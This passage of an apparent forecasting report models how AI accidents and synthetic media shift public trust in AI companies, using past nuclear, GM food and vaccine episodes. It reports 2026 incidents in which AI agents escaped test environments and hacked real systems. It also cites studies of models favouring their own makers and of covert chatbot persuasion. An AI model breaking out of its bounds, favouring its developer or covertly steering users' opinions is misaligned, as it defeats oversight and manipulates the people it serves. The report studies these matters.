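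It helps to express a drop in trust as a share of the people who were favourable to begin with. The proportion of drivers who were not afraid of self-driving cars fell from 37% to 27%, a drop of 10 percentage points, or 27% of the initially unafraid group. Drops measured in points don't transfer well between countries or technologies, because an industry that only 24% of people trust can't lose 30 points.

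### Is trust easier to destroy than to build?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to lose than to gain, which he called the asymmetry principle. He gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its management. The bad news had much larger effects. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had been given the power to shut the plant down. Slovic's explanation was that accidents are more visible than safety, which is mostly the absence of events, that people find bad news more credible, and that people who distrust an organisation avoid experiences that might change their minds.

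Later studies found the same pattern but reached different conclusions about its cause. Poortinga and Pidgeon's *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food and again found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. But the British public already disliked GM food, so bad news may have counted for more because it matched what people believed. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear and food industries in which people's initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. People who trusted an industry tended to keep trusting it.

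These two explanations lead to different models of trust in AI. If bad news always counts for more than good news, every incident lowers trust. If people mainly weigh news by what they already believe, an incident confirms the views of the many Americans who distrust AI companies, has little effect on firm supporters, and mostly changes the minds of people in between.

People may lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, cite an experiment by Dietvorst and others that found this with algorithmic and human forecasters. An AI system could therefore lose the public's trust even if it causes fewer accidents than the people it replaces.

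The students in Slovic's study rated imaginary events one at a time, so the study can't show how long a loss of trust lasts. If every bad event reduced trust more than a good one restored it, and these effects never faded, airlines would have lost all public trust decades ago. A modeller who includes this asymmetry therefore also needs to include a half-life for the effects of events on trust.

### How a small event becomes a large one

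The Three Mile Island accident caused no immediate deaths, but it damaged the nuclear industry across the United States. In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and their co-authors proposed an explanation they called the social amplification of risk. An event serves as a signal of how dangerous a technology is. News organisations, scientists, campaigners and officials pass the signal on, and each can strengthen or weaken it. The public's response then has "ripple effects" on other companies, industries and regulators. An accident's value as a signal depends less on the death toll than on whether it suggests that the people in charge don't understand the technology they are running.

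In a 1992 study of 128 hazardous events in the United States, Ortwin Renn and colleagues found that the number of people exposed to a hazard predicted the public response better than the number killed or injured. Lynn Frewer and colleagues followed British opinion through the intense coverage of GM food in 1999. Perceived risk rose while coverage was at its height and fell once it died down. Perceived benefits also fell during the coverage, but they had not recovered a year later. A model that used a single half-life for both perceptions would not capture this difference.

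The framework has drawn two reasonable criticisms. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, objected in 1988 that talk of amplification encourages officials to treat public alarm as a distortion to correct. A more serious problem for forecasters is that the framework can accommodate any outcome, since it can explain an outcry after an accident as society amplifying the signal and a muted response as society weakening it. The framework gives a modeller a list of things to check, such as who is talking about an incident and whether they agree, but it doesn't provide any numbers.

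### Past episodes

The table covers six episodes, with Fukushima listed separately for three countries. The fourth column gives the fall as a share of the people who were initially favourable.

| Episode | Measure | Before and after | Favourable people lost | Later level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Approve of building more nuclear plants (CBS News) | 69% in 1977, 46% in 1979 | 33% | 34% in 1986, after Chernobyl; 57% in 2008 |
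| Fukushima, seen from Japan, 2011 | Favour nuclear power (WIN-Gallup) | 62%, 39% | 37% | No majority for restarting reactors until 2023 (Asahi Shimbun) |
| Fukushima, seen from Britain | Support new nuclear plants (Ipsos MORI) | 47%, 36% | 23% | 50% by December 2011 |
| Fukushima, seen from the United States | Favour nuclear energy (Gallup) | 57%, then 57% a year later | None after a year | No lasting change |
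| GM food after the BSE crisis, Britain | Support GM food (Eurobarometer) | 52% in 1996, 37% in 1999 | 29% | 44% in 2010 |
| GM food after the BSE crisis, France | Same | 43%, 28% | 35% | 16% in 2010 |
| Cutter polio vaccine, United States, 1955 | Vaccination, since no matched polls | Programme halted for weeks | Unknown | Polio cases fell 81% from 1955 to 1957 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Willingness to fly on it (Barclays) | No earlier poll; 44% would wait a year or more | Unknown | Passengers came back |
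| Uber test car, United States, 2018 | Not afraid to ride in a self-driving car (AAA) | 37%, 27% | 27% | 29% in 2019 |

Some of the figures are less reliable than others, even though the range from 23% to 37% looks narrow. CBS News asked its baseline question almost two years before Three Mile Island, and support for nuclear power was already slipping, so the accident probably caused only part of that fall. WIN-Gallup asked people in Japan only after the earthquake what they had thought before it, and people who have just changed their minds often misremember their earlier views.

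The GM food case suggests how distrust might spread from one issue to another. BSE ("mad cow disease") had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it may have made Europeans readier to believe the worst about GM food, without directly causing support to fall. British ministers spent years assuring people that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that the disease had probably killed people. When GM food arrived, Europeans heard similar assurances from the same kinds of official. BSE is therefore a popular and plausible explanation for the fall in support, but 52% of people in Britain still supported GM food in the Eurobarometer that autumn, months after the announcement. Support fell over the next three years, when unlabelled American soya also arrived and a scientist made a disputed claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats.

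Japan gives a better measure of spread because pollsters asked about several institutions. In Edelman's annual survey of educated people who follow the news, trust in the energy industry fell from 75% to 29% after Fukushima, while trust in government fell from 51% to 25%. The industry lost 61% of the people who trusted it and the government lost 51%, so the spread was about 0.8 (51/61). The government had regulated the reactors and ran the evacuation, so people had good reason to blame it too.

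Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, is at the other extreme. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, and the company withheld details from regulators. Cruise lost its permit and later its funding. Yet AAA found that 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. People could blame Cruise without changing their view of the technology, and Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

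### What made some shocks last

Fukushima provides the cleanest comparison because people in different countries were reacting to the same accident. In Britain, support for new plants had recovered to above its pre-accident level within nine months. CBS News found American approval at 43% shortly after the accident, 14 points lower than in 2008, but Gallup's series shows no loss a year later. In Japan, the Pew Research Center found that the share of people who wanted to reduce the use of nuclear power rose from 44% a few weeks after the accident to 70% a year later. Evacuated towns, contaminated farmland and a government inquiry kept the accident in the news there, whereas for people in Britain it was frightening news from abroad.

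Repeated accidents also affect trust. American approval of new nuclear plants fell to 34% after Chernobyl in 1986, lower than after Three Mile Island. Passengers had been flying on the 737 MAX without much protest for three years when a panel blew off one in flight in January 2024. Use of a filter on the travel site Kayak that lets customers avoid the plane then rose fifteenfold. Passengers hadn't forgotten the two MAX crashes that had killed 346 people, the second of them almost five years earlier.

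The Cutter incident damaged public trust less than might be expected. Some batches of a new polio vaccine contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people, many of them children, and killed ten. But investigators soon traced the cases to one manufacturer, the government halted the programme and tightened testing, and parents were still terrified of polio. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, note that people tend to trust those who seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. A quick and specific explanation shows the knowledge and honesty that the BSE assurances turned out to lack.

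Trust in AI companies may recover less easily after an accident than trust in the polio vaccine did after the Cutter incident. A faulty vaccine can be traced to a batch and a factory, but developers often can't say exactly why a model did something. Parents in 1955 also had a strong reason to return to the vaccine because they feared polio. Few people currently fear life without AI that much, although that could change if AI were curing diseases.

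With so few episodes, these explanations are only hypotheses, and several of the proposed causes occurred together. Japan had direct harm, official failures and years of coverage, so we can't tell from its experience which of them made the shock persist.

### The accidents nobody remembers

Researchers who study public trust choose famous accidents, which became famous partly because the public reacted strongly. A forecaster who averages only those accidents will overestimate how much the next one will change trust. For example, books about public trust cover Three Mile Island, which killed no one, rather than the January 1961 explosion at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, which killed three operators.

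The bias could be large. Suppose a technology has 20 serious accidents. Four become famous and drive away 30% of its supporters each, while the other 16 drive away 2% each. The average loss is 30% for the famous accidents but under 8% for all 20. Nobody knows before an accident whether it will become famous, so the scenario should either use the lower average or give each accident a one-in-five chance of becoming famous.

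Pollsters often write a question because of a disaster, so there is no earlier result to compare with, and they drop it when interest fades, so the polls miss the recovery. It would be better to choose accidents by a rule that ignores public reaction, such as every crash that killed more than 100 people, and then look for polls that were already running. AI incidents come closer to this standard because pollsters were regularly asking about AI before the incidents.

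### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Bad news about AI was frequent in the second half of 2025. In July, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. In August, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in attempts to break into about thirty organisations.

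The Pew Research Center's yearly survey covers all of this. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. With 3,488 people in the latest survey, a two-point change is too small to distinguish from noise. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 47% to 55%, but they had also become much more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs, which explains the rise at least as well as the incidents do.

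The same survey recorded one large jump in concern, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. That year, ChatGPT came out and prominent researchers warned publicly about extinction, but no AI disaster happened. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, so the shift shows no sign of fading. A product launch that makes a technology feel real to people may change opinion more than most accidents do.

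The incidents of summer 2026 were more alarming. In July the AI software platform Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. The models belonged to OpenAI, whose staff hadn't realised that models had escaped from a test for a second time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes how the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet from a supposedly closed environment. They went to Hugging Face for help solving their test.

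Other companies then reported similar events. Anthropic's models had gained access to three organisations' systems. A Meta model, told to hack a fictitious company, broke into a real one whose website used the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that both cases involved the contractor Irregular, which had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet. Around the start of September, new reports revealed that hundreds of OpenAI agents had taken part in the escape. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* covered the alarm that followed.

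OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

### Polls before and after the hacks

YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) gives a baseline from May, when 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. Days after the July disclosure of an AI break-in, YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* put those figures at 63%, 24% and 2%. The drop evidently arises because the July percentages include people who weren't sure and the May percentages don't, since the May figures add up to 100% and the July figures to 89%. Among people with an opinion, the July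 figures become 71%, 27% and 2%, the same as in May.

Quinnipiac asked Americans before and after the summer's incidents whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, 53% did. If each poll had about 1,200 respondents and a design effect like Annenberg's, the margin of error on the change is about five points, so the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. The hacks might have had a small effect, but one far smaller than Three Mile Island's.

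Fear of catastrophe seems to have grown more. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

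The hacks are only one possible cause. The poll described in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) came out after warnings from industry figures, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of warnings. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump opposed one. That disagreement could explain why liberals became more worried and conservatives didn't, since people tend to follow the politicians they already support, whereas an accident alone should frighten both groups.

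| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 50%, 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | +2, within the noise |
| AI developing too fast, among those with a view (YouGov) | 71%, May 2026 | 71%, July 2026 | None |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2, within the noise |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 | +19, with several possible causes |

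The social amplification framework fits this sequence fairly well. The first disclosures in July had no visible effect on opinion. Concern rose in September, after a second wave of reporting and after well-known people in the industry had told the public how to interpret it. But the framework would also have fit the opposite result, and the midterm election campaign, which was under way by then, may have contributed to the rise.

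OpenAI's pause is even harder to assess. AP-NORC was interviewing during it and Navigator started the day it ended, but a pause can affect the results only if people have heard of it, so the forecaster has to use news coverage to date the shock. Navigator's net favourability for AI rose between September and October, which gives no sign of a sharp fall. A pause could move trust either way, because it reveals that something went wrong but also shows that the company stopped. Slovic's students gave the most credit to a board of outsiders that could close the plant, which is a stronger assurance than a company stopping itself for eleven days.

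Researchers could estimate how the Hugging Face disclosure changed trust by using Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which draws on interviews from 5 July to 1 August. They could compare people who answered before the news with people who answered after it, since both groups came from the same panel and were asked the same questions. They would need to check that the groups were otherwise alike, because early respondents often differ from late ones. McClain and Park's June survey and Annenberg's panel, which finished its latest wave in July, would make good baselines if the pollsters repeat their questions.

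### Why opinion barely moved

The victims were companies, nobody died, and most people couldn't have told that anything had happened. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) adds that researchers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards and that the models were trying to complete their tests, not rebelling. The experts Axios consulted blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Such an explanation makes the event seem fixable, as it did for the Cutter vaccine. The explanation probably shouldn't have been entirely reassuring, because OpenAI's agent escaped by finding a software flaw that nobody knew about.

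Many people also had no trust to lose, including the 45% of Americans who had none in AI company leaders. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023.

Misuse might affect opinion more than escaped agents do. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. But a misuse incident has a human culprit, who may get much of the blame. After the Chinese hacking campaign of 2025, Americans could blame China, Anthropic or both. The damage to an AI company will depend on whether people think it could have prevented the attack, so a scenario should include what the company knew and when.

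A simpler explanation is that the polls can't detect small effects. A true loss of two points would have been too small for any of them to detect. If such an incident happened every month and the losses didn't fade, they would add up to 24 points in a year, even though no single loss was measurable. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. Many small shocks could have contributed to that change, or none.

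### An estimate for the model

The figures below are for trust in the AI company responsible. Percentages refer to the people who trusted it just before the event.

| Event | Trust lost: low, central, high | Half-life: low, central, high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack or escape with no victims the public can identify | 0, 3%, 10% | 1, 2, 6 months | Polls from 2026; the half-life is a guess |
| Accident or attack that kills people or cuts off a vital service | 5%, 20%, 30% | 3, 9, 30 months | Uber, and Britain after Fukushima, reduced for selection |
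| National disaster, or a serious accident that the company concealed | 20%, 35%, 60% | 2 years, 8 years, no recovery | Japan after Fukushima, Three Mile Island |

The 10% in the top row comes from comparing the largest rise in expected harm that Quinnipiac's results allow, about three points, with the 34% of Americans who expect AI to do more good than harm. The central values are judgements. Concealment belongs in the bottom row because of the BSE case, though the Cruise case shows that a cover-up can ruin one company without harming its industry.

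For other AI companies, a spread of 0.5 is a sensible starting point, within a range from 0.1, as with Cruise, to 1. It should be at the high end when companies share a cause, as Anthropic and Meta did with Irregular. For government, the range is 0 to 0.8, and 0.3 seems reasonable unless officials had vouched for the system or were running it. An institution may also lose trust just by adopting AI. Collins and Jones asked separate groups of Americans how much they trusted institutions in general and institutions that use AI. On a seven-point scale, trust was 0.8 points lower for police precincts that use AI and 0.42 lower for companies, but slightly higher for government agencies. Any trust the police lost after a fatal error by their AI would therefore be on top of what they had lost by adopting it.

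Estimates for independent testers need more caution here than the comparison with Europe's police suggested for job loss, because testers' work is connected to AI accidents. In 2026, some accidents happened during tests. A spread of 0.3 is reasonable when a test causes the harm or misses the danger, and a spread of zero is reasonable when testers had warned about it.

Suppose an AI system cuts off power to a large city and the public blames the whole industry. With the central values, the share of Americans who trust AI company leaders falls from 24% to 19%, then recovers to nearly 22% after nine months. If a similar accident happens every three months, trust does not have time to recover and eventually settles at around 11% after each one. This assumes people react as strongly to the tenth accident as to the first. They may instead get used to accidents, or they may react more strongly because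 the pattern worries them more than any single accident, as with nuclear power after Chernobyl.

In a nine-month takeoff, the exact length of a long half-life hardly matters. A shock with a half-life of three years would still have 84% of its effect at the end, and one with a half-life of ten years would have 95%. A shock with a half-life of two months would have only 4%. Forecasters would do better to spend their time deciding which row of the table an accident belongs in, based on who was hurt and what the company admitted.

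Salience needs a separate estimate. AI rose ten points in Navigator's list of priorities between August and October, but the warnings and the election campaign must account for some of that rise, so an incident like the summer's might add about three points, with a range from zero to ten. If AI's salience fades as immigration's did earlier in the year, half of the increase would be gone in a month unless another incident or a politician renewed it.

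## Estimating how synthetic media changes trust

Synthetic media is AI-generated text, images, audio or video that can pass for human-made or real. It can change trust in three ways. People may believe something false, such as a fabricated video of an accident. They may stop believing things that are true. Or an AI system may persuade them to think better or worse of AI and the companies that make it. The first two effects can lower trust in any institution, including courts and newspapers that have nothing to do with AI. The third can raise or lower trust in AI companies, so a model that combines all three as "misinformation" will sometimes predict a change in the wrong direction.

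### Believing false content

People are bad at spotting fakes. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a quiz taken by 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. About half of them looked at three pairs of pictures and tried to identify the AI-made ones. They got 28% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers.

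People who can't spot a fake may still doubt what it shows. In a British experiment published in 2020, 2,005 people watched all or part of a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Two groups saw short clips that didn't reveal the video was fake. A third saw the full video, which shows that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice. Between 15% and 16% of those who saw the clips thought Obama had really said it, as did 17% of those who saw the full video. Leaving out the reveal therefore didn't increase the share of people fooled, but the insult was out of character for Obama, and a more plausible fake might fool more people.

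Elections have tested synthetic media on a much larger scale. A robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice had little impact in 2024, despite officials' fears of an "AI apocalypse", according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from $50,000 in 2024 to over $137 million, for 220 advertisements, in the 2026 midterm campaign, as Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports. Yet the advertisements didn't sway voters, according to Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas.

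A single win doesn't prove that the deepfakes did Talarico no harm, and *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still lists the technology's effectiveness as an open question. But if synthetic advertisements could easily change votes, spending on this scale should have produced at least one clear case.

The fake most likely to matter in a takeoff is a plausible one that appears just after a real accident, when nobody knows the facts. Fakes can already get into the news. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in news outlets around the world, some of which published them. Chatbots may not help people check, because most of the ones Ahmed's colleagues tested couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video,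 even their own.

A forecaster can treat a fake event as an ordinary trust shock that affects only the people who believe it. The British experiment suggests that about 15% of people would believe an unlikely story. The shock should fade within weeks if someone trustworthy debunks the story.

### Doubting true content

The British clips had a clearer effect on doubt. Between 35% and 37% of people who saw them weren't sure whether Obama had made the remark, against 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. Multiplying the two effects gives a drop in trust of 0.015 on a four-step scale, or half a point out of 100. Even that may be too high, because the experiment randomised which video people saw but not whether they were unsure, so something else could explain why unsure people were less trusting.

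The German quiz was a stronger reminder that pictures can be fake, and it lowered average trust in six news sources by slightly over one point out of 100. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by about half as much. But readers who took that quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days than readers who took an ordinary news quiz, and about a third fewer cancelled their subscriptions over five months. Campante and colleagues argue that a reliable source becomes more valuable when its competitors get worse faster than it does. Their follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample, found no lasting effect on concern or trust.

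Similarly, people might depend more on an independent tester of AI systems even while trusting it slightly less. But the tester would need a good reputation to start with. Nearly all the German readers were subscribers who already trusted the newspaper. An AI company whose leaders are trusted by 24% of the public can't expect the same loyalty.

Some evidence suggests that synthetic media damages trust more widely. Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans during the 2024 election and another 1,000 after it. Those who thought they had seen more synthetic campaign material had less confidence in the results. But people who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect that a video is fake, so the surveys can't show whether the distrust or the perceived exposure came first.

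Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as fake. In five experiments in 2021 and 2022, over 15,000 American adults read about or watched real scandals. Some then saw the politician claim that the story was false or a deepfake and either stress how hard it is to know what is true or blame opponents.

These claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations when they answered written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed a politician who did not respond, and 32–34% opposed one who did. The claims won over some supporters of the other party and worked better than an apology. They failed in three out of four cases when they answered video. They also had no detectable effect on trust in the media, so a false claim can help a politician without making people more cynical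 in general.

The leak in *AI 2027* is a written memo, the kind of evidence that is easiest to dismiss, and OpenBrain could call it a forgery. In the experiment that measured belief most clearly, dismissal cut the share of people who believed the scandal from 44% to about 35%, or by a fifth. If only believers lose trust in the company, the trust shock would also shrink by a fifth. The time needed to authenticate the memo could matter more than this reduction. Investigators might need weeks, and in *AI 2027* the committee votes soon after the leak.

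Video may become easier to dismiss. The last of these experiments took place in November 2022, before convincing AI video was cheap to make. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that by September 2026, experts worried that voters would both fall for fakes and start to doubt what was real.

### Persuasion by AI

AI systems are now better than expert humans at changing minds in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved their ratings by about 13 points out of 100, compared with about 8 for elite debaters, including four world champions, and 7 for professional canvassers.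 In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the decay was steady, the median gap of ten months implies a half-life of between three and four months.

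These participants had agreed to a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

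The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. One reason for the difference is that 40% of people in the covert group never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to bring it up. But even those who did encounter the arguments moved far less than people in the open conversation, because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument.

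Chatbots also have few opportunities to persuade people in ordinary use. In late September 2026, only 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. An accident could quickly raise that share, because people would ask their chatbots what had happened and whom to blame. AI persuasion might therefore have a much larger effect just after a shock than in quiet months.

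People wouldn't need to trust the chatbot much for this to work. Xinhua describes a survey in which only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information, but about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary.

### Could a company repair its reputation with its own models?

Some AI models already favour the companies that made them. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were less critical of their own company than of others, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba were not. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15 and OpenAI's 0.04. The newest models from the four companies whose models showed favouritism showed the least, perhaps because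 they are fairer or because they recognised the test. Finke and Casper don't claim that the companies intended the favouritism.

Other tests give mixed results. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 gave slightly better odds of human-level AI when a question mentioned Anthropic, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave worse odds when it mentioned Google. *Relative Bias* (2025) reports that Meta's public chatbot was evasive about Meta, while the downloadable version of the same model wasn't. Finke and Casper tested Meta's downloadable models, so they could have missed favouritism that Meta added to its product.

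None of these tests measured whether readers trusted the company more afterward. The nearest evidence is a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, who paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. A chatbot instructed to be positive improved their views by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, and by 0.101 three weeks later. If the standard deviation is 25 points, as assumed earlier for job loss, the first effect is about 4 points out of 100.

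If a fifth of American adults had a conversation like that about an AI company after an accident, average trust would rise by about 0.8 points, and the share who trust AI company leaders would rise from 24% to about 25%. If half of adults had such a conversation, and it worked as well as the open conversation about basic income, the share would rise by five or six percentage points, enough to make up for the blackout in the previous section. But half of the gain would disappear within one to four months, so the company would have to keep persuading people.

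It would also be defending itself, unlike the chatbots in these experiments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that labelling a chatbot as AI made little difference, but disclosing its intent to persuade showed more promise in making people wary. Participants also judged the sponsor harshly. Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade helps too. Journalists and rival companies would be glad to give that warning, and rivals' models could also argue the other side.

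Secret persuasion seems likely to lose a company more trust than it gains. In the eight-week experiment, people in the covert group found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it, even though few could have known what it was doing. Auditors could also find the bias by comparing answers to the same questions over time. If the public reacted to exposure as it would to a concealed accident, the company would lose about 35% of the people who trust it, or eight percentage points. A campaign that gains one point would then lose trust on average if the chance of exposure were above about one in eight.

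That calculation assumes today's models and a company that cares about its reputation next year. The superhuman model in *AI 2027*, which is instructed to improve public sentiment, might do much better. If AI persuades mainly by supplying more claims, people's reading speed limits how persuasive it can be. But a more capable system could find other methods, and no experiment puts an upper limit on how well those would work.

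### Slow drift or sudden collapse

A general loss of trust could happen gradually, as people encounter more fakes and become a little warier each time. The evidence for this is weak. One deceptive video lowered trust in social media news by half a point, and a humiliating quiz lowered trust across several sources by about one point, with no sign of the effect a year later. For trust to fall by three points a year, people would have to get two or three reminders as strong as the quiz every year and forget none of them.

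The argument for a sudden collapse depends on a threshold. People may go on believing video as long as most of it is real, then suddenly stop after a famous fake causes a panic or starts a riot. Small experiments couldn't detect that threshold in advance. Everyone would also learn at the same time that everyone else had stopped believing video, which would make it easier for politicians and companies to deny anything.

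The 2026 election is evidence against an imminent collapse, since voters faced far more synthetic advertising than before and still seem to have made up their minds in the usual ways. The German readers are further evidence, since they responded to doubt by relying more on a newspaper they knew. A collapse could still begin among people who have no such source. For most forecasts, it is better to model a collapse in a separate run of the scenario, with a probability of perhaps one in twenty, than to include it in the average.

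A collapse of trust in recordings and leaked documents wouldn't necessarily hurt AI companies. News of an accident would change fewer minds, and people would fall back on their existing opinions. A company could then escape blame for something it did, though it would have just as much trouble proving its innocence.

### An estimate for the model

Synthetic media is best modeled as a multiplier on other trust shocks, because its most consistent measured effect is on whether people accept a particular piece of bad news. Any general drift in trust should be small, and a forecaster can leave it out of a nine-month takeoff, where it would lower trust by less than half a point under the central estimate below.

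| Effect | Form in the model | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General doubt about what is real | Points of trust out of 100 lost per year, any institution | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | Campante and colleagues; the yearly rate is a guess |
| Company calls a true document fake | Multiplier on the trust shock | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Schiff and colleagues, who studied politicians |
| Company calls a true video fake | Multiplier on the trust shock | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | Same |
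| Company's models openly defend it after a shock | Percentage points of trust regained, with a half-life of one to four months | 0 | 1 | 6 | Velez and colleagues; the reach is a guess |

The multiplier should be 1 for anything people experience themselves, such as a blackout in their city, because they won't believe a claim that it was faked. It should also return to 1 once investigators prove that the evidence is real. If the company knew it was real all along, the forecaster should treat the event as a concealed accident.

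For example, suppose a leaked memo would make 35% of the people who trust a company stop trusting it. Trust would fall from 24% to just under 16%. If the company dismisses the memo as fake, trust falls only to about 17%. The difference of less than two points is smaller than the error in most polls, so the denial is worth modelling mainly when a decision is due before anyone can check the memo.

AI persuasion also adds uncertainty, because its effect depends on whose models people use and what those models argue. A single central value can't represent this uncertainty, so a forecaster could widen the range for trust in AI companies by two points in each direction at the start of a takeoff and by ten near the end, when people may consult AI about most things. Both figures are guesses. The range for published polls should be wider still, because of AI-written survey answers.

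## Linking distrust to regulation and other responses

By December 2026, two-thirds of American voters wanted more regulation of AI and only a quarter of adults trusted the leaders of AI companies. But Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Distrust rarely leads to regulation by itself. Enough people have to care about the issue for politicians to notice, and usually an event has to make waiting look dangerous. Someone also needs to have a workable proposal ready, and everyone with the power to block it has to agree, give up or be outvoted.

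The American gun debate shows how much blocking matters. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, and a Democratic and a Republican senator wrote a bill to extend the checks. In April 2013 the bill got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Congress didn't pass a major gun law until June 2022, a month after another school shooting.

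Low trust in AI companies makes it harder for them to calm the public after an accident and less politically risky for politicians to vote against them. But someone must still draft a bill and win enough votes in the Senate. A forecaster who models regulation as a direct function of trust will therefore often predict rules too early, and will miss rules that arrive without a change in trust.

### Theories of how opinion becomes policy

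Christopher Wlezien, an American political scientist, compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 paper. People want a certain amount of policy and notice roughly how much the government provides. Pollsters who ask whether there should be "more" or "less" pick up the difference:

*D* = *W* − *P*,

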